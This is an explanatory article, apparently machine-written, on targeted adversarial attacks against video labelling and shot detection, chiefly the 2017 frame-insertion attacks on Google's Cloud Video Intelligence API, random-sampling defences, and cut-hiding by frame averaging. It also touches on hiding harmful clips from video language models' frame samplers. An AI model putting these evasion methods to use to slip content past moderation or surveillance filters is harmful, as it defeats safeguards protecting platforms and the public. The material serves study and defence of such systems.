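# Targeted adversarial attacks on video classification and shot detection

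## What is an attack on video analysis?

Video analysis software takes a video file and returns a description that other programs can use. The description may be a list of labels such as "train" or "railroad crossing", a list of the times when the picture switches from one camera to another, or an answer in plain sentences. An attack on such software is a deliberate edit to the video that makes the software return what the attacker wants, while a person watching still recognises the original content.

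An early attack dates from March 2017, just after Google launched its Cloud Video Intelligence API, which labels videos for other companies' programs. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, changed the labels the API gave Google's own sample videos by inserting a still picture every two seconds. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, then extended the work to shot detection, which finds the frames where one shot (a continuous run of frames from a single camera) changes to the next. They also stated the attacker's problem in general form.

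People use this software to search large archives, find one event in hours of surveillance footage, and keep forbidden material off video platforms. An edited video could appear in unrelated searches, hide an event from a surveillance review, or get illegal content past a filter. In *VCR-Bench*, a public test suite for video classifiers, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) still give content moderation and surveillance as practical reasons to study the problem.

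### From a file to a list of labels

A digital video consists of sound and a series of still images called frames. The frame rate is the number of frames shown per second (fps). It is 24 for cinema film and 25, 30, 50 or 60 for various cameras and broadcast standards. Raw frames take up a lot of space, so a codec compresses the video for storage and decompresses it for viewing or analysis. Most codecs lose some information during compression. They simplify each frame and store only what changes between neighbouring frames.

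The software first decodes the video, so it analyzes the codec's reconstruction of each frame, which can differ slightly from the pixel values the attacker wrote. Hosseini and colleagues expected compression to filter out much of the faint noise that many attacks on image classifiers depend on.

The system then subsamples the video, keeping a small subset of the frames and ignoring the rest. A one-minute video at 25 fps has 1,500 frames. A person crossing a room hardly moves in the twenty-fifth of a second between frames, so most frames are nearly identical to their neighbours. Analysing all 1,500 takes 25 times as much computation as analysing one per second and usually adds little. The saving is substantial for a large platform. YouTube reported in 2015 that users uploaded more than 400 hours of video every minute, and 400 hours contains 36 million frames at 25 fps but only 1.44 million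 at one frame per second.

Current systems also save computation by sampling frames. Google's Gemini models, which take video as input and answer in text, sample one frame per second by default, according to Google's documentation. Each frame uses 66 or 258 tokens (the units in which a language model's input is counted), depending on the chosen resolution. At the higher figure, all 1,500 frames of a one-minute video at 25 frames per second would use 387,000 tokens, while the 60 sampled frames use 15,480. Google warns that fast action may lose detail at this sampling rate. Some newer Gemini models can also choose which parts of a video to load.

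The third step is frame analysis. In the simplest design, a classifier treats each sampled frame as a separate photograph and scores it for every label it has learned. The system then pools the scores, for instance by averaging, and returns the labels with the highest results. Suppose 50 of 60 sampled frames score 0.9 for "animal" and the other ten score 0.1. The average is about 0.77, and the system returns "animal". Each sampled frame has a weight of one sixtieth in that average, while the 1,440 frames that the sampler skipped have no effect on it, even though a viewer sees them too.

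Many research classifiers analyse short clips instead of single frames, so that they can use motion as evidence. Plinskiy and colleagues describe a test suite that decodes the video, picks clips by a fixed rule, resizes and crops the frames to suit the classifier, obtains scores for each clip and pools them into one label for the video. They caution that published robustness figures can depend as much on choices such as clip length, frame spacing and the pooling rule as on the classifier's behaviour.

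According to Google Cloud's *Analyze videos for labels*, customers can request labels for a whole video or a selected segment, for each shot, or for single frames, which the service samples at one per second. Each label includes the time at which the thing appears, which makes a video searchable almost like a text document. This kind of search depends on the system correctly detecting where each shot begins and ends.

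### Finding the shots

Editors join shots with cuts or gradual transitions. At a cut, the first frame of one shot immediately follows the last frame of the previous shot. In a gradual transition, such as a dissolve or a wipe, one shot replaces the other over multiple frames. Traditional shot detection measures how much each frame differs from the one before and marks a boundary wherever the difference exceeds a threshold.

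One way to measure the difference is to subtract the two frames pixel by pixel and add up the absolute values. Another is to compare histograms, which count how many pixels have each level of brightness. If a person walks across a room, many pixels change but the counts stay much the same, so the histogram method is less affected by movement within a shot.

Most recent detectors replace these hand-made measures with neural networks but follow a similar outline. In the usual method, as described in *PERSIST* (Lin, Stippel and colleagues, 2026), the network processes a short window of frames and gives each frame a boundary score between 0 and 1, then a final step applies a threshold and groups the results into shots. The paper's own detector takes windows of 64 frames, about two and a half seconds at 25 fps, and shrinks every frame to 27 by 48 pixels. A shot detector can't skip frames as freely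 as a labelling system can, because a cut lies between two adjacent frames and a coarse sample would blur its position, but it can use a lower resolution. Frames of this size have less than one percent of the pixels in the 300-by-500 frames that Hosseini and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

Shot detectors also make mistakes without any attacker. Camera shake, flashes, motion blur and damaged film can produce a sharp jump between frames where no new shot begins. Lin and colleagues attribute these false boundaries to a reliance on local change. A shaken camera returns to the same scene, but a detector that measures only the jump cannot distinguish this from a new shot. An attacker who wants a false boundary can try to produce such a jump on purpose.

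Once the system has the shot boundaries, it can treat each shot as a short video and run the labelling steps again. An error in shot detection therefore carries over into the labels. If the detector misses the boundary between a street scene and an office scene, the system labels the two scenes as one shot, and the timings of its labels no longer match the events.

### Goals and access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that stays close to the original, by some measure of distance, and changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. In the classic case, the model misclassifies a picture that people read correctly. The 2017 image insertions fit that description only if "the model" means the whole video analysis system. The classifier correctly identified the inserted picture of a car, but the system relied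 on too few frames to represent the video.

A targeted attack has to produce the specific output the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack only has to make the output wrong. UCF101, a common collection of test videos, sorts human activities into 101 classes, so an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 100 wrong labels and a targeted attack with only one. A wrong label may be enough to get a video past a filter, but someone who wants a video to appear in searches for a certain event needs the label of that event.

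Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of tested videos on which the attack achieves its goal. Plinskiy and colleagues count only videos that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Otherwise, they could mistake a poor classifier's ordinary errors for successful attacks in an untargeted test.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, including its gradients, which show how each output would change if a pixel changed slightly. A black-box attack does not use the internals. Some black-box attackers can send videos to the system and read its outputs, and NIST distinguishes those who receive confidence scores from those who receive only the final label. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its learned parameters.

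Hosseini and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker who knows nothing about the training data, the model or the processing steps, but can submit any video and read the result, roughly as an ordinary customer can. The white-box assumption is much less realistic for a commercial service, and researchers keep it mainly to test systems against the worst case. Similarly, they expect defences to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, because a defence that holds only against attackers who are unaware of it offers little assurance.

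An attacker who can't inspect the target model may still have a similar one, called a surrogate. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses full access to the surrogate's internals to compute an edit that fools it, then uses the edited video on the target. The edit transfers if it also works on the target. It doesn't always, but models trained for the same task often share weaknesses. NIST cites several studies in which separately trained models learned overlapping decision boundaries, the borders in the space of possible inputs where a model's answer changes.

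### The attacker's problem

Hosseini and colleagues put the task into one line:

Find X* such that F(X*) = y* and ||X − X*|| ≤ ε.

X is the original video, a sequence of T frames starting with X₁, and X* is the edited video. F is the whole analysis system, including decoding and sampling, and F(X*) is its output for the edited video. The attacker's chosen output is y*. The perturbation is the difference between the two videos. The double bars denote a norm, which combines all the pixel differences into a single measure of size. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size allowed.

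The target y* depends on the task. For labelling, y* is a set of labels, and F(X*) = y* requires the system to return only labels that the attacker wants. An attack meant to get a wildlife film labelled "car" therefore fails if the system returns both "car" and "animal". For shot detection, y* is a pattern of shot changes, so the attacker may want to remove some boundaries and add others. An untargeted attack only requires F(X*) to differ from the correct output.

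Other papers combine the same elements differently. *TenAd* (Haghjooei and Rezghi, 2025) states the untargeted problem as a search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model's answer wrong, with no budget fixed in advance. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018) minimises a weighted sum of two terms, the size of the perturbation and how far the model's output is from the goal, which standard gradient methods can do.

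Solving it is harder for video than for a photograph, mainly because a video has far more values to adjust. A colour frame of 300 by 500 pixels holds 450,000 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. One minute of video at 25 fps holds 675 million. Haghjooei and Rezghi point out that a black-box attacker needs a great many queries to search a space this large, and that these queries take time and may reveal the attack. They also note that video is highly redundant, so many attackers alter only a few key frames.

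### Measuring the edit

The formula doesn't specify which norm to use, and for video that choice determines which edits count as small. Replacing one frame in 25 alters only 4% of the frames, but it can change a pixel by the full range of values, normally 0 (black) to 255 (white). Faint noise changes pixels in every frame by a few levels.

A simplified case shows how far the measures diverge. In one second of video at 25 fps, an attacker could replace a single frame with a picture that differs from it by 75 levels at every pixel, or add noise that shifts every pixel of every frame by 3 levels.

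| Measure over the 25 frames | One frame replaced | Noise in every frame |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel value (the L∞ norm) | 75 levels | 3 levels |
| Root-mean-square change (the L2 norm, scaled) | 15 levels | 3 levels |
| Average absolute change (the L1 norm, scaled) | 3 levels | 3 levels |
| Share of frames changed | 4% | 100% |

The two edits are equally large on average. The largest change in the replaced frame is 25 times that of the noise, but the noise affects 25 times as many frames. Plinskiy and colleagues set the budget for their white-box attacks at ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 of its 255 levels. The noise is well within that limit, and the replaced frame exceeds it. A rule that allowed any change to at most one frame in 25 would instead permit the replaced frame and exclude the noise.

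Attacks on still images can also be limited in the number of changes they make. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of image classifiers, lets the attacker change at most k pixels, each to any value. For video, the natural unit to count is often the whole frame, so NIST divides attacks on video classifiers into sparse attacks, which alter a few frames, and dense attacks, which alter all of them.

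Wei and colleagues used a norm that lies between the two kinds of limit. It adds up the L2 size of the perturbation in each frame. An ordinary L2 norm squares every change, so small changes scattered over many frames add almost nothing to it. With the summed norm, removing a little of the perturbation from a nearly clean frame lowers the total as much as removing the same amount from a heavily edited one, so the search tends to leave whole frames untouched.

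Their experiments show how the strength of the edit varies with the number of frames changed. They attacked networks that carry information forward from one frame to the next, using 40-frame videos from UCF101, and counted any wrong answer as a success. The attack succeeded every time when it could change all 40 frames or only eight, 91.8% of the time with four, and 59.7% with one. Their score for the average change in pixel values rose from 0.07 with 40 frames to 1.93 with one. These are white-box results from 2018, on a type of network that few would choose today, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the trade-off is easy to understand, since an attacker with fewer frames to work on has to change each of them more.

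Unlike a limit on pixel values, a limit on frames means the attacker must choose which frames to use. There are 91,390 ways to pick four frames out of 40. An attacker who has worked out which frames the system samples can skip most of that search.

Pixel subtraction is not a meaningful measure of some edits. If an attacker inserts a frame without removing one, every later frame moves back one place, so X − X* subtracts frames that do not correspond. Shifting the whole picture slightly to one side similarly misaligns pixels within a frame. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites such spatial transformations as edits that can look realistic despite a large pixel distance.

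Hosseini and colleagues set a separate limit for each kind of edit instead of using one norm: a low rate for inserted pictures, a minimum rate of distinct frames per second when frames are removed, and a signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) for altered frames. They tied ε to whether a viewer can still make out the content of the original video, which is a looser condition than invisibility. Under their definition, an attack could succeed even if a viewer noticed a flicker every second, as long as the viewer could still tell that the film was about animals.

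## How can one frame per second decide a video's labels?

In March 2017 Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API was still in private beta, according to Motherboard, but anyone could submit a video held in Google's cloud storage through a demonstration website. Hosseini and colleagues ran their first tests there on 24 March, using three sample films that Google offered on the site: one about animals, one called "GoogleFiber" and one about the primatologist Jane Goodall.

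The API labeled the original animal film "Animal", "Wildlife", "Zoo", "Terrestrial animal", "Nature", "Tourism" and "Tourist destination", which is a fair description. The team then inserted a photograph of a car, a building, a plate of food or a laptop once every two seconds (one frame in 50 at 25 fps). In all twelve combinations of film and picture, the labels for the whole film described only the inserted picture. The laptop version of the Goodall film was labeled "Laptop" (91% confidence), "Personal computer" (83%), "Consumer electronics" (51%), "Computer monitor" (41%) and "Computer hardware" (41%).

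The paper showed that the edit worked but did not explain why, saying only that the pictures went in "appropriate places". Quartz's *Artificial intelligence used by Google to scan videos could easily be tricked* noted at the time that the team had not figured out why the attack succeeded. Quartz also corrected its story to explain that YouTube used a separate set of algorithms, so the tests are not direct evidence about YouTube's filters. Google did not respond to either outlet.

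The team returned to the API in April with videos designed to show which frames it was reading, and published the answer in August.

### Finding the frames that count

Hosseini and colleagues first tested whether the API was consistent by submitting the same video several times, and they got identical labels, confidence scores and shot changes. If the API drew new frames at random for each request, the scores would almost certainly have differed slightly, so this result rules out that method. The API could still be using any fixed rule, including reading all the frames, or reusing a random-looking selection that it made once.

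Next they made a one-minute video in which every frame was the same photograph of a building. All ten labels fitted the picture, from "Building" to "Courthouse". Because the frames are identical, any sampling rule gives the same labels, so if an edit changes the labels, the edited frames must be responsible.

They then made a copy with a picture of a car in the first frame of every second. At 25 fps, that is 60 of the 1,500 frames, and the other 1,440 still showed the building. The API returned 14 labels, all about cars, including "Sedan", "Bumper" and three models of Audi. A system that read every frame and weighted them equally would be unlikely to do this, since frames of the building outnumbered frames of the car 24 to 1.

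Another copy had the same car in the *second* frame of every second, so it contained just as many car frames with the same spacing, each a twenty-fifth of a second later. This time every label was about the building. The labels therefore depended on the position of the car frames. This rules out a system that reads every frame and reacts to anything unusual, or to any car, because it would have labelled the two copies alike.

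The team then tried the third frame, the fourth and every later position in the second, and none of these copies produced a car label. They found the same pattern in videos of different content, length, frame rate, quality and compression format. Changing the soundtrack did not change the output. They concluded that the labelling algorithm was equivalent to one that receives only the first frame of each second. They inferred this from the API's behavior, since they never had access to Google's code.

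The API's labels for individual shots followed the same rule. Each inserted picture also made the API start a new shot, so every edited copy had 60 shots, one per second. All 60 shots had car labels when the car was in the first frame of each second, and building labels when it was anywhere else. If the car opened each shot and the API labelled shots from their opening frames, the car labels should have appeared wherever the car was placed. They did not, so the API seems to have sampled frames at fixed times, regardless of where shots began.

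The experiments don't rule out a lower sampling rate for the video labels. The car reappeared every second in all of them, so a system that took its labels from the first frame of every other second would have given the same results. The shot labels are better evidence for one frame per second, because each of the 60 one-second shots had a label, and the API presumably read at least one frame from each shot to label it.

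### The edited films

Once the team knew the rule, they repeated the twelve combinations of film and picture, placing the picture in the first frame of every second. The table compares the highest-scoring label in these tests with the March results.

| Inserted picture | Top label | March, one picture every two seconds | April, one picture every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | "Audi" | 98% | 98% |
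| Building, in the animal film | "Building" | 89% | 97% |
| Building, in the other two films | "Classical architecture" | 95% | 95% |
| Plate of food | "Pasta" or "Noodle" | 99% | 99% |
| Laptop | "Laptop" | 91% | 98% |

The April scores run from 95% to 99%, so the API labeled the altered films with high confidence. All the shot labels also changed to match the inserted picture. The March study had found that changing every shot label took one picture per second, twice the rate that was enough to change the whole film's labels.

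Hosseini and colleagues also tried other videos and describe the attack as consistently successful, but they don't say how many they tried or give a success rate. They document only twelve attempts, all successful. These attempts were not independent, since they reused three films and four pictures, and all three films were Google's own samples. Even if they had been independent, a true success rate as low as 78% would produce twelve straight successes about one time in 20.

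If the classifier never receives the other 24 frames of each second, they can't affect the video's labels, whatever they show. The team pointed out that an attacker could replace the first frame of every second with the matching frame from a second film. The altered film would then get the same video labels as the second film, even though the two share only one frame per second.

### Making the edit smaller

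Replacing a whole frame is a large change, so the team looked for smaller edits that still worked. One was to insert the picture less often. Inserting it once every two seconds was still enough to set all the video labels, as in March. At lower rates, some videos got labels for both the picture and the original film.

They also blended the picture into the frame. Each altered pixel was 75% original film and 25% inserted picture:

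new frame = 0.75 × original frame + 0.25 × inserted picture

The blend changes each pixel value by at most a quarter of the full range, about 64 levels out of 255. The API still returned only labels related to the inserted picture.

This result is stranger than that of the full replacement, where "car" was the correct label for the frames the API read. Here, each blended frame is mostly the original film with a faint car over it, yet the API labeled the car and not the film. The paper doesn't explain why. The reason may be that the car was identical in every sampled frame while the film behind it kept changing, so combining the frames strengthened the car and blurred everything else. Nobody seems to have tested this hypothesis on this system.

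The third edit was an untargeted attack that added impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise, which sets a random share of the values in a frame to either 0 or 255. At a density of 5%, it changes about 22,500 of the 450,000 values in a 300-by-500 colour frame. When the team added this noise to the first frame of each second, the API returned labels they called entirely irrelevant.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) gives a rough comparison of the three edits:

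PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / average squared change in pixel value)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and Hosseini and colleagues cite 20 decibels as the usual minimum for an acceptable noisy image. If the inserted picture differs from the film by 75 levels at every pixel, replacing the frame gives a PSNR of 10.6 decibels, and the 25% blend gives 22.7. Impulse noise at 5% reaches at most 19 decibels, when the original frame is a uniform mid-grey, so even the best case falls just short of the guideline. The team's own rules allowed heavier noise if it appeared in only about one frame per second.

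The same team had also tested noise on Google's separate service for still images in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017). Changing all the labels took an average noise density of 14.25% across 100 photographs, and a density of 35% worked every time. The 5% figure for video is hard to compare with that average because it is a single density that worked on an unstated number of videos.

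The team also tried videos made of adversarial examples, but reported in a footnote that the API was robust to them. The footnote leaves out which classifier they used to compute the examples and how many videos they tried, so it doesn't establish whether the perturbations failed to transfer or the codec removed them.

### Why was a picture every two seconds enough?

If the API read one frame per second, a picture inserted every two seconds made up only half of the frames it read. The other half still showed animals or Jane Goodall. It is puzzling that the labels reflected none of these frames, and neither paper explains why.

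Neither of the two simplest ways of pooling frame scores explains the API's output. If a car scored 98% in half the frames and nearly zero in the others, its average would be about 49%, but the API reported 98%. Taking each label's highest score across frames would explain the 98%, but then "Animal" should also have kept its high score, and it disappeared. Both arguments assume that the displayed confidence was the pooled score, with no further adjustment.

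The API may have read fewer frames for its video labels than for its shot labels, perhaps one every two seconds. If the pictures were in the right places, it would then have read no frames of the original film. This would explain the missing animal labels and the 98% for the car. It would also explain why the shot labels needed twice as many pictures, and why mixed labels began to appear at lower rates. The April experiments can't rule out this possibility.

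The rise in the laptop score from 91% to 98% is weak evidence against this idea. The score should not have risen if the API received only laptop pictures in both months, but other scores and labels also varied when they should have been constant. In April, when the inserted picture was in every frame that the API supposedly read, the API labeled the same plate of food "Pasta" in two films and "Noodle" in the third. Compression may have altered the picture slightly in each film, and Google may have updated the beta service between the two sets of tests.

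Alternatively, the API may have read every second and combined the frames in a more complex way. Google researchers had already published such methods in *YouTube-8M* (Abu-El-Haija, Kothari and colleagues, 2016), which compared several ways to label a collection of about eight million videos, decoded at one frame per second. When they scored each frame separately and averaged the scores, the top label was right for 50.8% of the videos. This rose to 60.5% when they first averaged the frames' *features*, the lists of numbers in which a neural network summarises an image, and then classified the average with logistic regression. A more flexible classifier, which also received measures of how the features varied and their highest values, reached 63.3%.

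With averaged features, half the frames can control the outcome. A logistic regression gives each label a raw score, s, and turns it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Averaging the features is equivalent to averaging the raw scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car picture has a raw score of +8 for "car" and −8 for "animal", while the film's own frames have −2 for "car" and +2 for "animal". Averaging them equally gives +3 for "car" and −3 for "animal", or probabilities of 95% and 5%. The clear photograph outweighs the footage, which supports its own label less strongly, and a cut-off of, say, 40% would remove "animal" from the list.

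The published laptop scores don't fit this simplest version either. For the probability to fall only from 98% to 91% when film frames replaced half the laptops, those frames would need a probability of about 68% for "laptop", which is far too high for a film about animals. This arithmetic doesn't apply to a more flexible classifier, but its score should still depend on the film, and the laptop scored 91% in all three.

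On balance, coarser sampling for the video labels fits the scores better, but they don't settle the matter. Putting the picture in the first frame of only the odd-numbered seconds, and then of only the even-numbered ones, could have settled it. If the API read every other second, one version would have changed all the labels and the other none. If it read every second, both versions should have given similar results. Neither paper reports this comparison, and Google has since changed the service. Google's researchers knew how to build the *YouTube-8M* methods in 2016, but there is no evidence that the API used any of them.

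### Reading random frames instead

The attack depends on knowing which frames the system will read, so Hosseini and colleagues proposed choosing them at random while keeping the same sampling rate. They calculate in an appendix how often the system would still pick up an inserted picture under random sampling.

Let the video have r frames per second. The attacker replaces K of them, and the system reads L of them, chosen at random without repeats. C(r, L) is the number of ways to choose L frames out of r. Only r − K frames are still original, so C(r − K, L) of those choices avoid every inserted picture. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of avoiding them all, and the chance of reading at least one inserted picture in a given second is therefore:

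P = 1 − C(r − K, L) / C(r, L)

When the system reads one frame per second (L = 1), this reduces to K/r. With two inserted pictures at 25 fps, the chance is 2/25, or 8%. Choosing the positions carefully doesn't help the attacker, because the system is equally likely to read any frame in the second.

The system has a new 8% chance of reading one of the pictures every second. Over a minute, its chance of missing them all is 0.92 to the 60th power, or about 0.7%, so it will almost certainly read at least one.

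| Frames replaced per second, of 25 | Chance of reading an inserted frame in one second | Chance of reading at least one in a minute | Average number among the 60 frames read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 91% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 8% | 99% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 20% | over 99.9% | 12 |
| 13 | 52% | over 99.9% | 31.2 |

Random sampling therefore reduces the inserted pictures' share of the frames read from 100%, under fixed sampling, to about 8%. An attacker would have to replace about half of the film to fill half of the sample. With only two inserted pictures per second, the chance that 30 or more of the 60 frames read are inserted ones is less than one in a million billion.

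Reading more frames doesn't change the average share of inserted frames among those read. With K = 2, increasing L from 1 to 2 raises the chance of reading at least one inserted frame in a given second from 8% to 15.7%, but the system also reads twice as many original frames on average. The expected number of inserted frames read is KL/r, which is K/r of the L frames read. Hosseini and colleagues give KL/r as an approximation for small K and L, but it is exact, since each frame read has a K/r chance of being an inserted one. Reading more frames does keep the share in any one video closer to the average.

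How much protection dilution gives depends on how the system pools frame scores. If it averages them, a "car" label that scores 98% in 8% of the frames ends up with about 8%, which is below any sensible cut-off. With the invented raw scores from the previous section, "car" would get 23% and "animal" 77%. But if the system keeps each label's highest frame score, one sampled picture is enough to add "car" with 98% confidence, and this would happen in about 99 out of 100 minute-long videos. The original labels would remain, so the attack would fail by the strict definition, which allows only the attacker's labels. The video would still turn up in searches for cars.

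Abu-El-Haija and colleagues chose the average rather than the maximum to reduce the effect of stray detections and to reflect how prominent each subject was in the whole video. For the classifier, an inserted picture that reaches only a few sampled frames is much like a stray detection.

Short shots get less protection than whole films. A one-second shot has a single sampled frame, so if that frame is an inserted picture, no other frames dilute it. With two inserted pictures per second, about 8% of such shots would have labels based entirely on the attacker's picture. In a three-second shot, the chance that at least two of the three sampled frames are inserted is just under 2%.

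### Testing the remedy

The team couldn't change how Google's system sampled videos, so they randomised where they inserted the picture instead. The chance of sampling an inserted frame is the same whether the sampling times or the insertion points are random. They replaced two randomly chosen frames in every second with the picture and submitted the video to the unmodified API. It returned mostly the same labels as for the original video, and none related to the inserted picture.

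This outcome is expected if the system averages scores across frames, since averaging dilutes the effect of individual frames. It is evidence against a rule that keeps the highest score from any frame. As with the other tests, the paper doesn't report how many videos were tested or how much difference "mostly the same" allows.

Hosseini and colleagues also concluded that random sampling would not reduce the system's performance, but their experiment can't show this. The API was still reading evenly spaced frames, so the experiment measured how a few stray pictures affected it, not how well it labels ordinary videos from randomly chosen frames. Sampling one random frame per second also gives uneven coverage, because two consecutive samples may be adjacent frames or nearly two seconds apart.

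Better evidence on accuracy comes from language models that take video as input. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Test-Time Temporal Sampling for Efficient MLLM Video Understanding*, drew several random sets of frames from each video, ran the model on each set and averaged the predictions. On VideoMME, a set of 2,700 questions about 900 videos, three models' accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. They were trying to make the models faster and ran no attacks. They also compared several random selections with a single ordinary selection, so some of the gain may come from covering more of the video. The result still suggests that random sampling doesn't have to reduce accuracy when the system draws more than one set of frames.

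Choosing frames at random has other drawbacks. The same video can get different labels on different days, which is awkward for customers who need to reproduce a result, and attackers must not be able to predict the choice. Random selection also helps only against edits to a small share of the frames. If an attacker blended a faint car into every frame, it would always pick an altered one.

### What a random sample can miss

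The formula for P also applies to real events. If something happens in K frames of a second, P is the chance that the system reads at least one of them. An event lasting four frames at 25 fps, about a sixth of a second, has a 16% chance of being read when the system takes one random frame per second. Raising that chance to 95% would require reading 13 of every 25 frames, which would give up about half of the computation that sampling one frame saves.

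The sampler reduces the influence of brief events and an attacker's inserted pictures alike. This mostly helps a system that summarises films, but it is a serious weakness in one that has to find a weapon visible for a few frames. An attacker who wants to hide something brief may not need to insert a picture.

Current systems can leave much longer gaps between frames. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video. The frames are eight seconds apart, so a four-second clip can fit between two of them. Evenly spaced frames miss a randomly placed clip about half the time, and an attacker who knows their positions can place the clip where it is always missed. If the 16 frames are instead chosen at random from the whole video, the chance of missing the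 clip is about 58% wherever it is. Random sampling therefore prevents an attacker from guaranteeing a miss, but it is slightly worse than even spacing at catching clips that nobody has tried to hide.

Cao and colleagues mainly blame the small number of frames the models read, because a model that selected key frames also missed nearly all of the inserted clips. They suggest using an image model to check randomly selected frames separately, but warn that the extra computation may make this impractical. Filters that clean up frames after sampling can't recover material that the sampler skipped. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eleven such defences in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* and found that they gave limited and inconsistent protection. Zhu and colleagues therefore call for samplers that guarantee how much of a video they cover.

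A different approach is to choose frames by their content. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding*, built a sampler at ByteDance that divides a video into shots and takes two frames from each, one typical of the shot and one that stands out from it. They tested it on 8,000 short videos they had made, each with an anomaly lasting less than a second, and sampled one frame for every two seconds of video. Evenly spaced sampling caught the anomaly in 12.9% of the videos, and the new sampler caught it in 84.7%. When they replaced the unusual frame in each pair with a random one, the rate fell to 8.7%. Only half the frames in that version were random, so this isn't a full test of random sampling, but it shows that a few random frames help little with events this short.

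The advantage was much smaller on real footage, where events tend to last longer. On recordings of crime and violence, with one frame sampled every ten seconds, the new sampler caught 63.8% of the marked events, while evenly spaced sampling caught 60.6%. Zhao and colleagues report that TikTok uses the sampler in its moderation system, where it finds more harmful material that appears only briefly.

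Selecting unusual frames could bring back the problem that random sampling was meant to solve. Most of the test videos contained an inserted photograph, and the sampler was good at picking it out. An attacker who put one unrelated picture in each shot might therefore supply every unusual frame, and so half of the frames the classifier receives. If half the frames are enough to determine the labels, as may have been the case with Google's classifier in 2017, the sampler would give the hidden pictures far more weight than their share of the video. Zhao and colleagues tested whether their sampler finds brief content, but not whether an attacker could use it to control the labels.

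## How can a shot change be hidden or invented?

To change a film's labels, an attacker has to know which frames the system samples. The shot detector, however, compares neighbouring frames throughout the video, so an edit almost anywhere can create a false shot change. In the label experiments, every inserted picture started a new shot, whatever its position within the second. A targeted attack is harder because the attacker must also remove real shot changes.

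Hosseini and colleagues wrote a simple shot detector and edited each film until their detector gave the output they wanted, then submitted the film to Google. They expected the edits to work on Google's system too, because different detectors usually find similar boundaries. An attacker with black-box access could instead edit a boundary, submit the video and repeat until the output changed, but this might take many queries for every film.

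### Counting grey levels

Their detector converts every frame to grey and takes its histogram, Hₜ, with one count for each of the 256 grey levels. The difference between two successive frames is:

vₜ = ||Hₜ − Hₜ₋₁||₁

The detector computes vₜ by subtracting the counts level by level and adding up the absolute differences. It marks a shot change wherever vₜ is a local maximum (higher than the values on either side) and exceeds 30,000. It discards any shot shorter than 10 frames.

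The threshold is easier to judge as a share of the picture. A pixel that changes from level 60 to level 61 lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so it adds 2 to vₜ. A value of 30,000 therefore means that a net 15,000 pixels changed level, which is 10% of the 150,000 pixels in a 300-by-500 frame. The highest possible value is 300,000. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so if 20,000 pixels go from level 100 to 120 while another 20,000 go from 120 to 100, the histogram stays the same.

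Hosseini and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at the plots for several videos. Because the threshold is a raw pixel count, it suits only frames of roughly this size. In a 1920-by-1080 frame, 15,000 pixels are 0.7% of the picture, so ordinary movement would probably trigger the detector constantly.

On Google's three sample films, the shot changes from this detector mostly matched those from the API. The team concluded that Google's algorithm could be reduced to a search for large peaks in the histogram changes. They didn't count the matches and mismatches, and Google's detector may have worked quite differently inside, but the attack could transfer as long as both detectors reacted to the same edits.

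### Hiding a cut

To remove a cut, the team replaced each frame at the boundary with the average of that frame, the h frames before it and the h frames after it. They started with h = 1 and increased it by one until the histogram difference across the boundary fell below the threshold.

If a video cuts from plain frames at grey level 60 to plain frames at level 180, averaging with h = 1 changes the last frame of the old shot to 100 (the mean of 60, 60 and 180) and the first frame of the new shot to 140 (the mean of 60, 180 and 180). The step across the cut shrinks from 120 levels to 40. For any h, the two averages share all but one of their frames, so they differ by 120/(2h + 1).

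The paper's formula divides the sum by h instead of 2h + 1. This is almost certainly a misprint, because with h = 1 it would give levels of 300 and 420, above the maximum of 255. A more serious problem is that the procedure as written smooths only the two frames at the boundary, which leaves a large step between each of them and its unchanged neighbour.

| Frames averaged (2h + 1) | Levels of the two boundary frames | Step between them | Step to each unchanged neighbour |
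|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original cut) | 60 and 180 | 120 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 and 140 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 108 and 132 | 24 | 48 |
| 11 | 114.5 and 125.5 | 10.9 | 54.5 |
| 25 | 117.6 and 122.4 | 4.8 | 57.6 |

Smoothing two frames can reduce the largest step to a third of its original size, but no further. With a longer average, the jump reappears one frame earlier and one frame later. A real dissolve has to spread over more frames. If every frame near the boundary is averaged in the same way, 2h frames change, and the brightness rises from 60 to 180 in 2h + 1 equal steps. The team's plots show no peak above the threshold in the smoothed films, so they presumably smoothed the neighbouring frames too, or repeated the procedure on the new peaks.

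Plain grey frames are useful for working out the steps, but the histogram detector would still catch every one of them. When all 150,000 pixels share one level, a change of even a single level moves them all to a different count, and vₜ is 300,000. Smoothing works on real pictures because their pixels are spread over many levels, so a small shift leaves most of the counts nearly unchanged. If the levels form a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the whole picture becomes δ levels brighter, the difference is:

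v = 300,000 × (2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1)

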